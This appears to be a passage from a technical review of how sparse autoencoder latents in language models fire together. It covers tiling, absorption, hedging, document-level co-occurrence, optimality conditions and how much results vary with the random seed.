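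Suppose eight latents have directions 45 degrees apart around such a circle. A point that lies on one of these directions needs only that latent. A point 10 degrees further along needs two, with activations of 0.81 and 0.25, and a point halfway between two directions needs both at 0.54. As the point moves around the circle, each latent weakens while the next one strengthens, much as "some of" gives way to "all of". Researchers call this arrangement tiling, because each latent covers its own stretch of the circle.

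Tiling can produce strong associations. If the feature is present on 1% of tokens and its values are spread evenly round the circle, each latent is active on 0.25% of tokens and each pair of neighbours on 0.125%. Neighbours then fire together 200 times as often as chance predicts and have a Jaccard similarity of one third. Latents further apart never fire together. If the cut-off is below one third, the method of Clarke and colleagues joins all eight latents into one cluster, although no token activates more than two of them.

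Training can favour adding latents to a circle. With two latents at right angles, a point halfway between them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1, so adding one reduces the L1 penalty. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally that, under an L1 penalty, a dictionary that represents a multi-dimensional feature by its own axes is unstable, and that a continuous path connects it to a dictionary with a lower loss. The path leads toward many latents with nearly the same direction, each of which fires alone in its own region. Their proof applies more directly to the GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which were trained with an L1 penalty, than to Gemma Scope, whose training penalised the number of active latents.

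Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed tiling in small experiments. They trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile, and extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. They do not settle which case is closer to real language models.

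Tiling could also explain why larger dictionaries have fewer clusters. With enough latents on a circle, each point usually lies close to one latent's direction, and that latent alone represents it well. Neighbouring latents then rarely fire together, and the cluster breaks up even though the model still has the same circular feature. Composition would also lead to fewer clusters, so the decline isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

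### Tests on a newer model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling in Llama 3.1 8B. They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent surface, on which the model arranges a concept's values. They trained five types of autoencoder, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on one layer's activations over 500 million tokens. They then gave the model prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as a temperature, a colour, a year or a day of the week.

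They distinguish three ways in which latents could represent such a shape, each with its own pattern of co-occurrence:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of latents fires together for every value of the concept. All pairs in the group have positive associations.
- **Shattering:** each latent fires alone in its own region, so the associations are negative.
- **Dilution:** several overlapping latents fire in each region, and a different set fires in the next. Some pairs have positive associations and others negative ones.

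To measure the associations while allowing for the other latents, Bhalla and colleagues used the pairwise maximum-entropy model, which physicists call the Ising model.

In artificial data with known shapes, changing k in a TopK autoencoder produced all three patterns. Low values gave shattering, intermediate values gave capture and high values gave dilution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoders mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a concept well took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. For example, individual latents for years responded to overlapping ranges. Some also fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. This split between digit and decade resembles composition, so one cluster can result from both dilution and composition.

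The two studies also differ on how to find groups. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions because they expected a multi-dimensional feature to produce many such latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on three known concepts (colours, days and temperature). The Ising model and the directed rates (conditional co-activation) separated the concepts best, and similarity of direction failed. It can fail because latents in the same group can point in opposite directions. Among the eight latents on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but opposite latents have one of −1. The comparison used only the top three latents for each concept, so it is limited evidence about a whole dictionary.

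### Observations that would separate the explanations

Composition, ambiguity and tiling make different predictions about a cluster:

| Observation | Composition | Ambiguity | Tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the activations vary | Each latent follows its own property | One rises as the other falls | One rises as the other falls |
| Effect of clearer wording before the token | Little change | The latent for one reading takes over | The mixture remains |
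| The model's activation vectors | Form a grid of combinations | Lie between the vectors for clear readings | Follow a curve through intermediate values |
| A new dictionary for the same model | Finds similar latents | Finds similar latents | Divides the curve in different places |

Ambiguity and tiling can both produce a smooth exchange between two latents, and the most useful experiment for telling them apart is to change the wording before the token. "Most of the" describes a quantity between "some" and "all" even in clear context, so its mixture of latents should remain. If earlier text makes it obvious that "how" introduces a question, a mixture caused by ambiguity should disappear. On present evidence, tiling fits the exchange between "some of" and "all of" well, but the hub's constant activity in that cluster needs another explanation.

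The two can also overlap. If a model represents its confidence in two readings of a token as a position on a curve, an ambiguous token will lie partway along the curve, and the latents that cover that part will fire on it together.

To study composition, we can compare the latents active on a combination with those active on each part alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses artificial activation vectors that contain known features, and compares the set of latents for two features together with the union of the sets for each feature alone. It reports that the sets can support compositional structure in this controlled setting. In real text, the parts rarely occur alone. The days of the week come close, since the same word occurs both with and without a leading space.

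Engels and colleagues test the shape of the points directly. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature composed of unrelated properties should meet the first condition, because knowing one property doesn't help predict the other, while a circle meets neither. In GPT-2, they found that the weekday points looked less reducible than those of typical clusters.

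Bhalla and colleagues provide some evidence on the last row of the table. They compared autoencoders of different types trained on the same layer and found that the directions of individual latents matched poorly. On prompts about a single concept, however, the autoencoders arranged that concept's values in very similar ways. Tiling predicts this, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve. But the difference in autoencoder type can also affect the latents by itself.

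### Whether latents still make sense one at a time

Clarke and colleagues argue that interpreting latents individually can still work. Most latents are isolated, and most of those in clusters have a meaning that is clear without looking at the others. For example, the latent for Friday fires on Friday, and a reader who knows what the "some of" and "all of" latents do separately can predict what they do together. They consider the hub for days of the week an exception and expect larger dictionaries to have fewer such cases.

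Clarke was less optimistic in an earlier talk on the project, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (October 2024), saying that only a subset of the groups could be interpreted by looking at latents independently. The study reports no count that would settle the matter. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable examples among clusters of five to seven latents, in what they describe as a non-exhaustive search. Such a search can show that a latent like the weekday hub exists, but it can't estimate how common such latents are. It is still not known what fraction of latents is best understood in groups, a question Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom raised in their funding application, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*.

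If tiling is common, their reply is weaker. A label such as "years around 1980" can accurately describe a latent that covers part of a curve without indicating that neighbouring latents continue the same feature. Someone reading the labels would see a list of separate concepts where the model has one. They could still use the labels, but they would not find a single latent that represents the year.

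Gemma 2 2B's clusters were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2 Small's, and the most active latents on a cluster's tokens were more often outside the cluster. In layer 0, a cluster covers the words "two" to "ten" but not "one". The latent for "one" points in the expected direction but rarely fires with the others, which Clarke and colleagues tentatively attribute to absorption.

### What later work has covered

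These results come from two small models and, for GPT-2 Small, dictionaries of fewer than 50,000 latents. Clarke and colleagues proposed repeating the work on Llama 3.1 8B and with other types of autoencoder, including BatchTopK. Bhalla and colleagues have since studied Llama 3.1 8B with five types of autoencoder. When they searched a BatchTopK dictionary without supplying any concepts, they found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

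Their study is the closest to a test on a newer model, but it doesn't report what share of latents is isolated or whether clusters shrink as dictionaries grow, and its method doesn't limit groups to 200 latents. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that grouping latents after training is unreliable, because many latents respond to parts of several concepts. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full 2024 procedure on a newer model or on a dictionary with millions of latents, so the reported decline in clusters as dictionaries grow remains untested at that scale.

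## Co-occurrence within passages and documents

Clarke and colleagues found clusters of latents linked by firing on the same token. A longer window, such as a passage or a document, contains far more pairs of latents. It also changes which pairs look associated, because latents that never fire on the same token can still respond to the same kind of text.

### How window length changes the counts

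Sparsity limits how many pairs of latents can fire together on a token but hardly limits how many can occur in a passage. In the example dictionary, 41 of 16,384 latents are active on an average token, which gives 820 pairs. A block of 256 tokens has about 10,496 activations. If no latent fired twice in the block, it would contain 55 million pairs, or 41% of all pairs in the dictionary. Three such blocks would have enough pair occurrences to cover every pair once, whereas single-token windows would need about 164,000 tokens.

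Real blocks have fewer pairs because latents repeat. The table shows how many distinct latents to expect in a block under three assumptions. The last row uses Ayonrinde's frequency curve.

| Assumption | Distinct latents in a block | Share of the dictionary's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No latent repeats | 10,496 | 41% |
| Latents fire independently and equally often | about 7,800 | 22% |
| Latents fire independently with unequal frequencies | about 4,000 | 6% |

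Even the last row is probably too high, because a passage usually stays on one subject and repeatedly activates the same latents. Nobody appears to have published a measured count for blocks of this length. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives a figure for a much longer window, a whole treebank (a collection of sentences annotated for grammar). In the Llama 3 8B autoencoder it used, 130,246 of the 131,072 latents fired at least once in the treebank. If the whole treebank were one window, nearly 99% of all pairs would co-occur, and the matrix would contain almost no information.

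Frequent latents appear in nearly every passage at much shorter passage lengths than rare latents do. If tokens were independent, a latent active on 1% of them would appear in 92% of 256-token blocks, and a dense latent would appear in practically all of them. The presence of such a latent therefore gives little information about which others are present. Dense latents still have the highest pair counts, but they can no longer be strongly associated with other latents.

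Rare latents, by contrast, become easier to study. Suppose two latents are each active on 0.025% of tokens, a tenth of the average. In 51 million tokens, we would expect them to fire on the same token about three times by chance. If we divide the same text into 200,000 blocks, we would expect both to fire in about 770 of them by chance, which is enough to detect a moderate association.

The window can also change the strength of an association. In an earlier example, latents C and D fired in the same 500 of 1,000 documents, 20 times in each. Their phi coefficient per token was 0.01, due entirely to shared topic. Per document, it is 1, the maximum, because in every document either both latents fire or neither does. An association can also change sign. The GPT-2 Small latents for Monday and Tuesday rarely if ever fire on the same token, but both would fire in a weekly timetable.

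Recording only whether a latent appears in a block also discards how often it fires, so a latent active on one token counts the same as one active on 200. Clavié and colleagues found this information somewhat useful for search. Their system worked slightly but consistently better when they summed a latent's activations over a document than when they kept only the highest one.

### Groups that follow the type of document

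Li and colleagues used 256-token blocks to find latents that fire in the same kind of document. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each of their 50,000 documents, giving at most 200,000 blocks. They then grouped the latents by spectral clustering, once for each of five association measures, including Jaccard and phi. This method treats the association between two latents as the strength of a link, and divides the latents so that links are strong within groups and weak between them.

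The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the method places every latent in one of them, so it can't show that the dictionary has three natural groups or that some latents belong to none. Clarke and colleagues' cut-off method, by contrast, left most latents isolated.

To find out what each group responds to, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and noted which group had the highest share of its latents active in each block. The Pile records the source of every document, so they could compare the groups across types of text. With three groups based on phi, they found:

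- one group that is most active on code and mathematics
- one that is most active on short text and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings
- one that is most active on scientific papers

Dividing the latents into two groups put roughly half in a group for code and mathematics and half in a group for English documents. Adding a third group mainly divided the English half. All five measures produced a group for code and mathematics, so that group doesn't depend on the choice of measure. But each block is labeled only by its most active group, even if the margin is tiny.

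### Whether the groups match the latents' directions

Li and colleagues call the groups "lobes", by analogy with regions of the brain. They tested in two ways whether latents in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions.

For the first test, they clustered the latents again, using only the cosine similarity of their directions. They then calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings, which measures how well a latent's group in one predicts its group in the other, corrected for chance agreement. For comparison, they recalculated it after randomly reassigning the labels of the direction-based clusters. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the values from the random labels.

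The other test used logistic regression to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. Li and colleagues trained the regression on 80% of the latents and measured its accuracy on the rest. When they replaced the real directions with random ones, accuracy fell by 74 standard deviations. In both tests, lobes based on phi matched the directions better than lobes based on the other four measures.

These results rule out the hypothesis that co-occurrence and direction are unrelated, but they don't measure how close the match is. With 16,384 latents, random relabelling gives almost the same mutual information every time, so even a modest match is many standard deviations above chance. If each clustering divided the latents into two halves, the two clusterings would agree on about 50% of latents by chance. Agreement on 64% would put the mutual information about 954 standard deviations above chance.

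The tests also don't explain the match. It may arise because latents with similar activation frequencies end up in the same lobe and also have similar directions. Frequency limits how high phi can be, and in another autoencoder for the same layer, Li and colleagues found that the directions of latents vary with frequency. They could test this explanation by exchanging labels only between latents that fire about equally often.

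Shared subject matter is another possible explanation for latents having similar directions. If the model adds a common component to its activation vectors throughout computer code, the directions of latents that help reconstruct those vectors may each include some of it. The directions would then be similar even if the latents fired on different tokens and responded to different aspects of the code.

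Li and colleagues found that pairs of latents with more similar directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, and that this tendency is clearer in layer 12 than in layer 0. Bhalla and colleagues, however, could not separate colours, days and temperatures by similarity of direction. The two results are compatible, because a latent's direction could reflect its broad subject without showing which concept it helps represent.

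### Autoencoders for whole documents

An autoencoder can work on an embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text, which removes the need to combine the latents of many tokens. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders separately on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts.

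Each abstract has only one vector, so sparsity again limits the number of pairs. With 16 active latents from a dictionary of 3,072, an abstract has 120 of the 4.7 million possible pairs. Two latents that fire together here also contribute to the same vector, although that vector summarises a whole abstract.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for "feature families", each with a general parent latent and several more specific children. They kept only latents whose activity a language model could predict well from their labels. For each pair, they calculated the share of one latent's activations in which the other also fired, used this share as the strength of the link between them, and discarded links below 0.1. They then kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Finally, they removed the parents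 and repeated the search to find smaller families.

If we reorder the co-occurrence matrix to put members of a family next to one another, the high counts should form square blocks along the diagonal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the study, calls this a "sparse block diagonal". The blocks are sparse because children fire with their parent but rarely with each other. For example, papers on image recognition and papers on translation might activate the same latent for neural networks but different latents for the task.

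The next table shows how pronounced this pattern is. Each ratio compares averages, and a value of 1 means no difference.

| Field | Active latents per abstract | Dictionary size | Parent with child, relative to child with child | Inside blocks, relative to outside | The same, weighted by activation strength | Latents in a clear family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 | 3,072 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 36% |
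| Astrophysics | 32 | 6,144 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 | 9,216 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 | 3,072 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 32 | 6,144 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 64 | 9,216 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 41% |

The co-occurrence matrix is only roughly block-diagonal. Pairs of latents inside blocks co-occur 1.78 to 8.35 times as often as pairs outside them, and the contrast is weakest in the largest dictionaries. In two of the machine learning autoencoders, it disappears when the counts take activation strength into account. Most latents don't belong to a clear family.

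Part of the contrast also follows from the method, because O'Neill and colleagues built the families from the same co-occurrences they then compared. Their cut-off of 0.1 doesn't correct for chance either, so a latent active on more than 10% of abstracts would look like the parent of a large family. Running the search on shuffled activations would show how much block structure the method produces by itself.

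### Finding unexpected patterns in datasets

Jiang and colleagues look for associated latents with dissimilar labels because such pairs can reveal a bias or an artefact in a dataset. They repeated their test with planted texts on a larger collection of 10,000 documents. The language model used for comparison received the documents in ten batches of 1,000. The planted texts were Croatian with emoticons, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The last kind contains two correlations, one between economics and style and one between economics and political slant. The table shows in how many of the ten batches the language model reported each correlation.

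| Planted correlation | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emoticons | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The search by latents again recovered the planted correlations, and the share of relevant pairs among those it returned rose with the number of planted texts. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it returned every pair above its cut-offs, while the language model could report at most ten correlations per batch. Someone still has to read the returned pairs to find the interesting ones.

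Jiang and colleagues also examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, a language model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired latents active in each example's prompt with latents active in its response. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts correlated with latents for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a set of mathematics problems whose answers included "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison did not find this correlation.

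They then gave Tulu-3 new prompts to see whether it had learned the pattern. It used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another model from the same family, never used it. The co-occurrence counts reflected a real effect of the training data, but confirming this required an experiment on Tulu-3.

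### Shared text and shared computation

Most of these associations have a simple explanation in the text. In The Pile, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for questions and answers co-occur with latents for software. Both appear in discussions from the programming site Stack Exchange, a major source for the collection. Latents for biographies co-occur with latents for category labels because Wikipedia articles contain both.

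Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort each latent they studied in text retrievers into one of three types, and the results also suggest that topic matters. Most respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology, about a third respond to particular words, and about 10% respond to a narrow concept, such as buying. However, topical latents may be more common in retrievers than in ordinary language models, because developers train retrievers to match texts by subject.

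Some pairs of latents co-occur in documents because they fire on the same token. Jiang and colleagues found that many of these pairs have misleading labels and respond to the same thing, so they removed pairs that co-occurred mostly on the same or neighbouring tokens. A researcher interested in the model's computation might instead keep only those pairs, since their latents contribute to the same vector or to vectors at neighbouring tokens.

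Latents that fire on tokens far apart can still interact, because a language model's attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. But passage-level counts can't distinguish this interaction from two latents responding separately to the same subject. In the Tulu-3 study, the latents came from Llama 3.3 70B, which only read the prompts and responses. The association between the latents reflected how another model had written the training data, and would have appeared even if they had no effect on one another.

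## How training the autoencoder changes which latents fire together

A latent can be inactive on a token even though the feature it usually represents is present. Training makes this likely for features that occur together, because it penalizes each additional active latent. As a result, some associations in a co-occurrence matrix are present or missing because of the autoencoder, not the language model or the text.

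### How a general latent switches off

The clearest case is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over the contribution of a more general one. In the earlier example from *A is for Absorption*, "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the token "short" always has both features, while many other tokens have only the parent. Suppose the two features have directions at right angles and each is present at strength 1. The activation vector for "short" is then the sum of the two directions.

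An autoencoder with one latent per feature reconstructs this vector exactly by activating both latents. It can also do so with the "short" latent alone, if that latent's direction lies halfway between the two features. The "starts with S" latent still fires on every other word that begins with S.

| On the token "short" | One latent per feature | "Short" latent carries both features |
|---|---|---|
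| Activation of the "starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

All the common training rules favour absorption, shown in the last column. The L1 penalty is lower when the activations have a smaller sum, and the JumpReLU penalty is lower when fewer latents are active. TopK has no penalty, but absorption leaves room for another latent to be active, which can reduce the error elsewhere. The study also found absorption with BatchTopK, in an experiment where inputs contained an average of 2.14 artificial features but only two latents per input could be active.

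Training can reach absorption gradually. The study's proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's encoder subtracts δ times the child's direction, and the child latent's decoder adds δ times the parent's. On "short", the parent latent then has an activation of 1 − δ and the child latent an activation of 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the average sum of activations is

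p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the parent. Raising δ always lowers this sum, so an optimiser has a reason to continue until δ reaches 1. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If training fixes its length at 1, as is common, the sum on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily.

### The effect on a pair count

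In the study's main toy experiment, an autoencoder with four latents learned from four artificial features at right angles. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent latent stopped firing on inputs with the child. For a million inputs, these frequencies imply the following counts:

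| | Underlying features | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Child | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both together | 50,000 | 0 |
| Chance level | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.40 | −0.11 |

The two features occur together four times as often as chance predicts, but their latents never fire together. Someone who had only the latents would conclude that the two concepts exclude each other. Neither more text nor a regression on the other latents would correct this mistake, since both use the same activations.

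Absorption is often only partial. In one experiment, the parent feature's strength varied, and the parent latent still fired weakly on some inputs with both features. Its activation was 0.22 when the parent feature had strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9 and zero at 0.75. A threshold of zero would count the pair on the two stronger inputs, and a threshold of 0.5 would count it on none. In another experiment, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The parent latent activated at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. The pair count would be correct here even though the activations are wrong.

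### How common absorption is

The researchers looked for absorption in real models using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has known answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activation vector directly. They then looked for latents that fired on the same words as the probe. No latent in the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the probes' accuracy.

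One of these autoencoders, for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, has a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only slightly similar to the probe's (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from the latent. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" feature on this token and getting it from the "short" latent.

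The study's absorption rate is the percentage of words absorbed, out of those the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if none of the latents for its first letter fire and one other latent, whose direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The study found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, L1 autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B, and both L1 and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, and they varied widely between letters. The study plots these rates but doesn't give an overall percentage.

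The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's contribution. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has already moved the letter information to another token. It covers only one family of features, so we don't know how many pairs in a whole dictionary have co-firing counts that are too low because of absorption.

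L0 also affects how accurate these counts are. First-letter latents rarely fired on wrong words at low L0 but missed many correct ones, while at high L0 they caught most correct words but also fired on many wrong ones. An autoencoder with low L0 could therefore undercount how often two concepts occur together, and one with high L0 could overcount it. A probe would give a better count than a latent for a feature that we can define in advance.

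### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. When a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature instead mixes in some of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this error hedging.

Minimizing reconstruction error can make a latent mix features that occur together. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent, and a parent feature is present alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%. If the latent points exactly at the parent, it recovers none of the child, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it tilts about 17 degrees toward the child, it reconstructs the parent slightly worse but recovers part of the child, and the error falls to 0.07. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for these frequencies and found its minimum at a mixture of the two features,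 with or without an L1 penalty.

Hedging, where a latent mixes correlated features, can occur even when the features don't form a hierarchy. In experiments with a single latent, the latent mixed features that tended to occur together, unless the L1 penalty was high and the correlation was low. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the feature that had no latent of its own, and a higher penalty didn't prevent this. When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it learned both kinds of correlated pair correctly.

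When a latent hedges, the missing feature has no latent of its own, so the co-occurrence matrix has no entry pairing it with the main feature. The hedging latent's counts with other latents can also be wrong. In the experiment with positive correlation, the main feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the missing feature was present without it on another 7.5%. A latent that mixes the two could fire on up to 32.5% of inputs and would appear associated with whatever accompanies the missing feature. Two latents that both include some of the same missing feature could fire together on a token where neither of their main features is present. Such activations would usually be weak, so a higher threshold should remove many of them.

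To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had included parts of features that now had their own latents, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Every dictionary showed some hedging, but it was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. The result is an average shift in direction and doesn't measure how much the number of times any two latents fire together would change.

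| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between the features | One implies the other, at least nearly always | Any correlation |
| Latents in the dictionary | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Cause | Pressure for few or weak activations | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Main effect on counts | Parent and child fire together too rarely | The pair is missing, and counts with other latents are distorted |

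A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Absorption may also help explain why Clarke and colleagues found smaller clusters in larger dictionaries. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone, which forces general latents to keep firing. But this first part is a small dictionary, so hedging increases. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between the two errors by weighting the parts differently, but both errors remained.

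### A condition for recovering features

These experiments raise the question of how much co-occurrence training can tolerate. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified training method recovers all underlying features if, among other conditions, they rarely occur together. For every pair of features i and j, the share of feature i's tokens that also have feature j must be well below

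1/√n

where n is the number of underlying features in the layer, not the number of latents or tokens. With 16,384 features, the limit is 0.78%. With a million, it is 0.1%.

The share for "short" and "starts with S" is 100%, so any hierarchy breaks the condition. Common features break it too, even when they are unrelated to other features. A feature present on 1% of tokens will be present on about 1% of the tokens of every unrelated feature, which is above the limit for 16,384 features. Ordinary text has many features this common, such as parts of speech, so the guarantee is unlikely to cover a real language model.

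The proof also assumes that each activation vector is an exact sum of a small, bounded number of features with non-negative strengths, and that the features have random, nearly perpendicular directions and similar frequencies. The training method fixes the latents' biases and lets each latent learn almost independently of the others, so several latents may learn the same feature, and these would fire together constantly. The latents' pair counts therefore need not equal the features' pair counts, even when the guarantee holds.

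Chen and colleagues tested the limit on artificial data with 256 features, for which 1/√n is 6.25%. The share of features that the autoencoder recovered fell sharply as the highest co-occurrence rate approached this value. This supports the limit for their training method and randomly generated features, but doesn't show that an ordinary autoencoder fails on every pair above it.

### Which pairs can remain after training

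In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that small changes can't improve, without assuming anything about how the data arose. His loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative activations and decoder directions of length 1. He lets the activations on each token take whatever values minimise this loss, without requiring an encoder to compute them.

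For two latents that are each sometimes off, the condition can be stated in terms of relative activation, which is a latent's activation on a token minus its average over all tokens, divided by that average. It is −1 when the latent is off and positive when the latent is more active than average. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie between the second latent's lowest and highest relative activations on tokens where the first latent is off. The same must hold with the latents exchanged.

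Suppose a dictionary had separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", with directions at right angles. Whenever the "starts with S" latent is off, the "short" latent is off too, so the only result is −1. The condition then requires a cosine similarity of 1, but the similarity is 0, so training can still lower the loss. After absorption, the "short" latent fires only when the "starts with S" latent is off, and the pair meets the condition.

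Dorrell concludes that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active. Two latents can still be strongly associated, because the condition concerns the range of activations and not how often each value occurs. In an earlier example, latent B fired 100 times, 80 of them with latent A. If B's activations on the other 20 tokens have typical values, the pair can meet the condition even though it fires together 80 times as often as chance predicts. Near-hierarchies can therefore appear in a co-occurrence matrix, but perfect ones tend not to. Latents can also meet the condition without matching separate features, as in the partial absorption with 5% exceptions.

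Dorrell also studied what happens as the dictionary grows without limit. Eventually, each direction among the activation vectors has its own latent. Each token then needs only one latent, so no two latents fire together, whatever the language model represents. His argument uses a dictionary of about n²/2 latents for n tokens, or 500 billion latents for a million tokens. No real autoencoder is close to this size, but the result shows that co-occurrence depends on dictionary size as well as on the language model.

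These results describe an ideal version of L1 training and may not hold exactly for TopK or JumpReLU. Dorrell did find that real autoencoders satisfy his conditions on their training data, but they increasingly violate them on less similar datasets. Counts from text unlike the training data may therefore include latents that fire only alongside others, a pattern that training would have removed on more similar text.

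### Different random seeds

Pair counts depend on the random seed that determines an autoencoder's starting weights, as well as on the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders that differ only in their seeds often don't have the same latents.

Researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents of one with those of another one-to-one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, maximizing total similarity each time. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The shared fraction was 42% for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

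We can compare a pair only if both latents have counterparts, so if 30% of latents have one, we can compare only 9% of the dictionary's pairs. For the Pythia autoencoders, the figure is about 18% of pairs. These pairs may account for a larger or smaller share of all sightings, because a latent's chance of having a counterpart depends on how often it fires. The rarest latents usually had none, while the most frequent often had one in all eight of the other autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained. But the relationship was irregular, and some latents without counterparts fired often.

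Many latents without a counterpart had clear meanings, so they are not necessarily noise. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one autoencoder. One autoencoder may therefore have a pair of strongly associated, interpretable latents while another has no equivalent pair. The second could still contain the same information, divided differently among its latents.

Training settings also affect the overlap:

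- Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced it, while longer training increased it.
- ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller L1 dictionaries had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

Chen and colleagues compared three seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B and also found TopK less consistent than L1 training, although they examined only the latents with the most distinctive activations. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences, because longer training and lower k increased the overlap even though both tend to increase absorption.

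Many co-occurrence studies use the Gemma Scope autoencoders, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder started from the same seed. Agreement between these autoencoders is therefore weak evidence that a result would hold with a different seed.

Paulo and Belrose compared the latents' weights, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues compared pair counts between seeds, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest evidence concerns groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues found agreement between different types of autoencoder, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which groups of latents stayed stable across training runs. A direct test would run the same text through several autoencoders trained with different seeds and compare the associations of matched pairs. For latents without a match, it could check whether the same tokens activate similar groups. Until someone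 does this, a pair count from one autoencoder describes how that autoencoder decomposes the model's activations, and another seed might give a different result.

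## Which co-occurrences affect what the model computes

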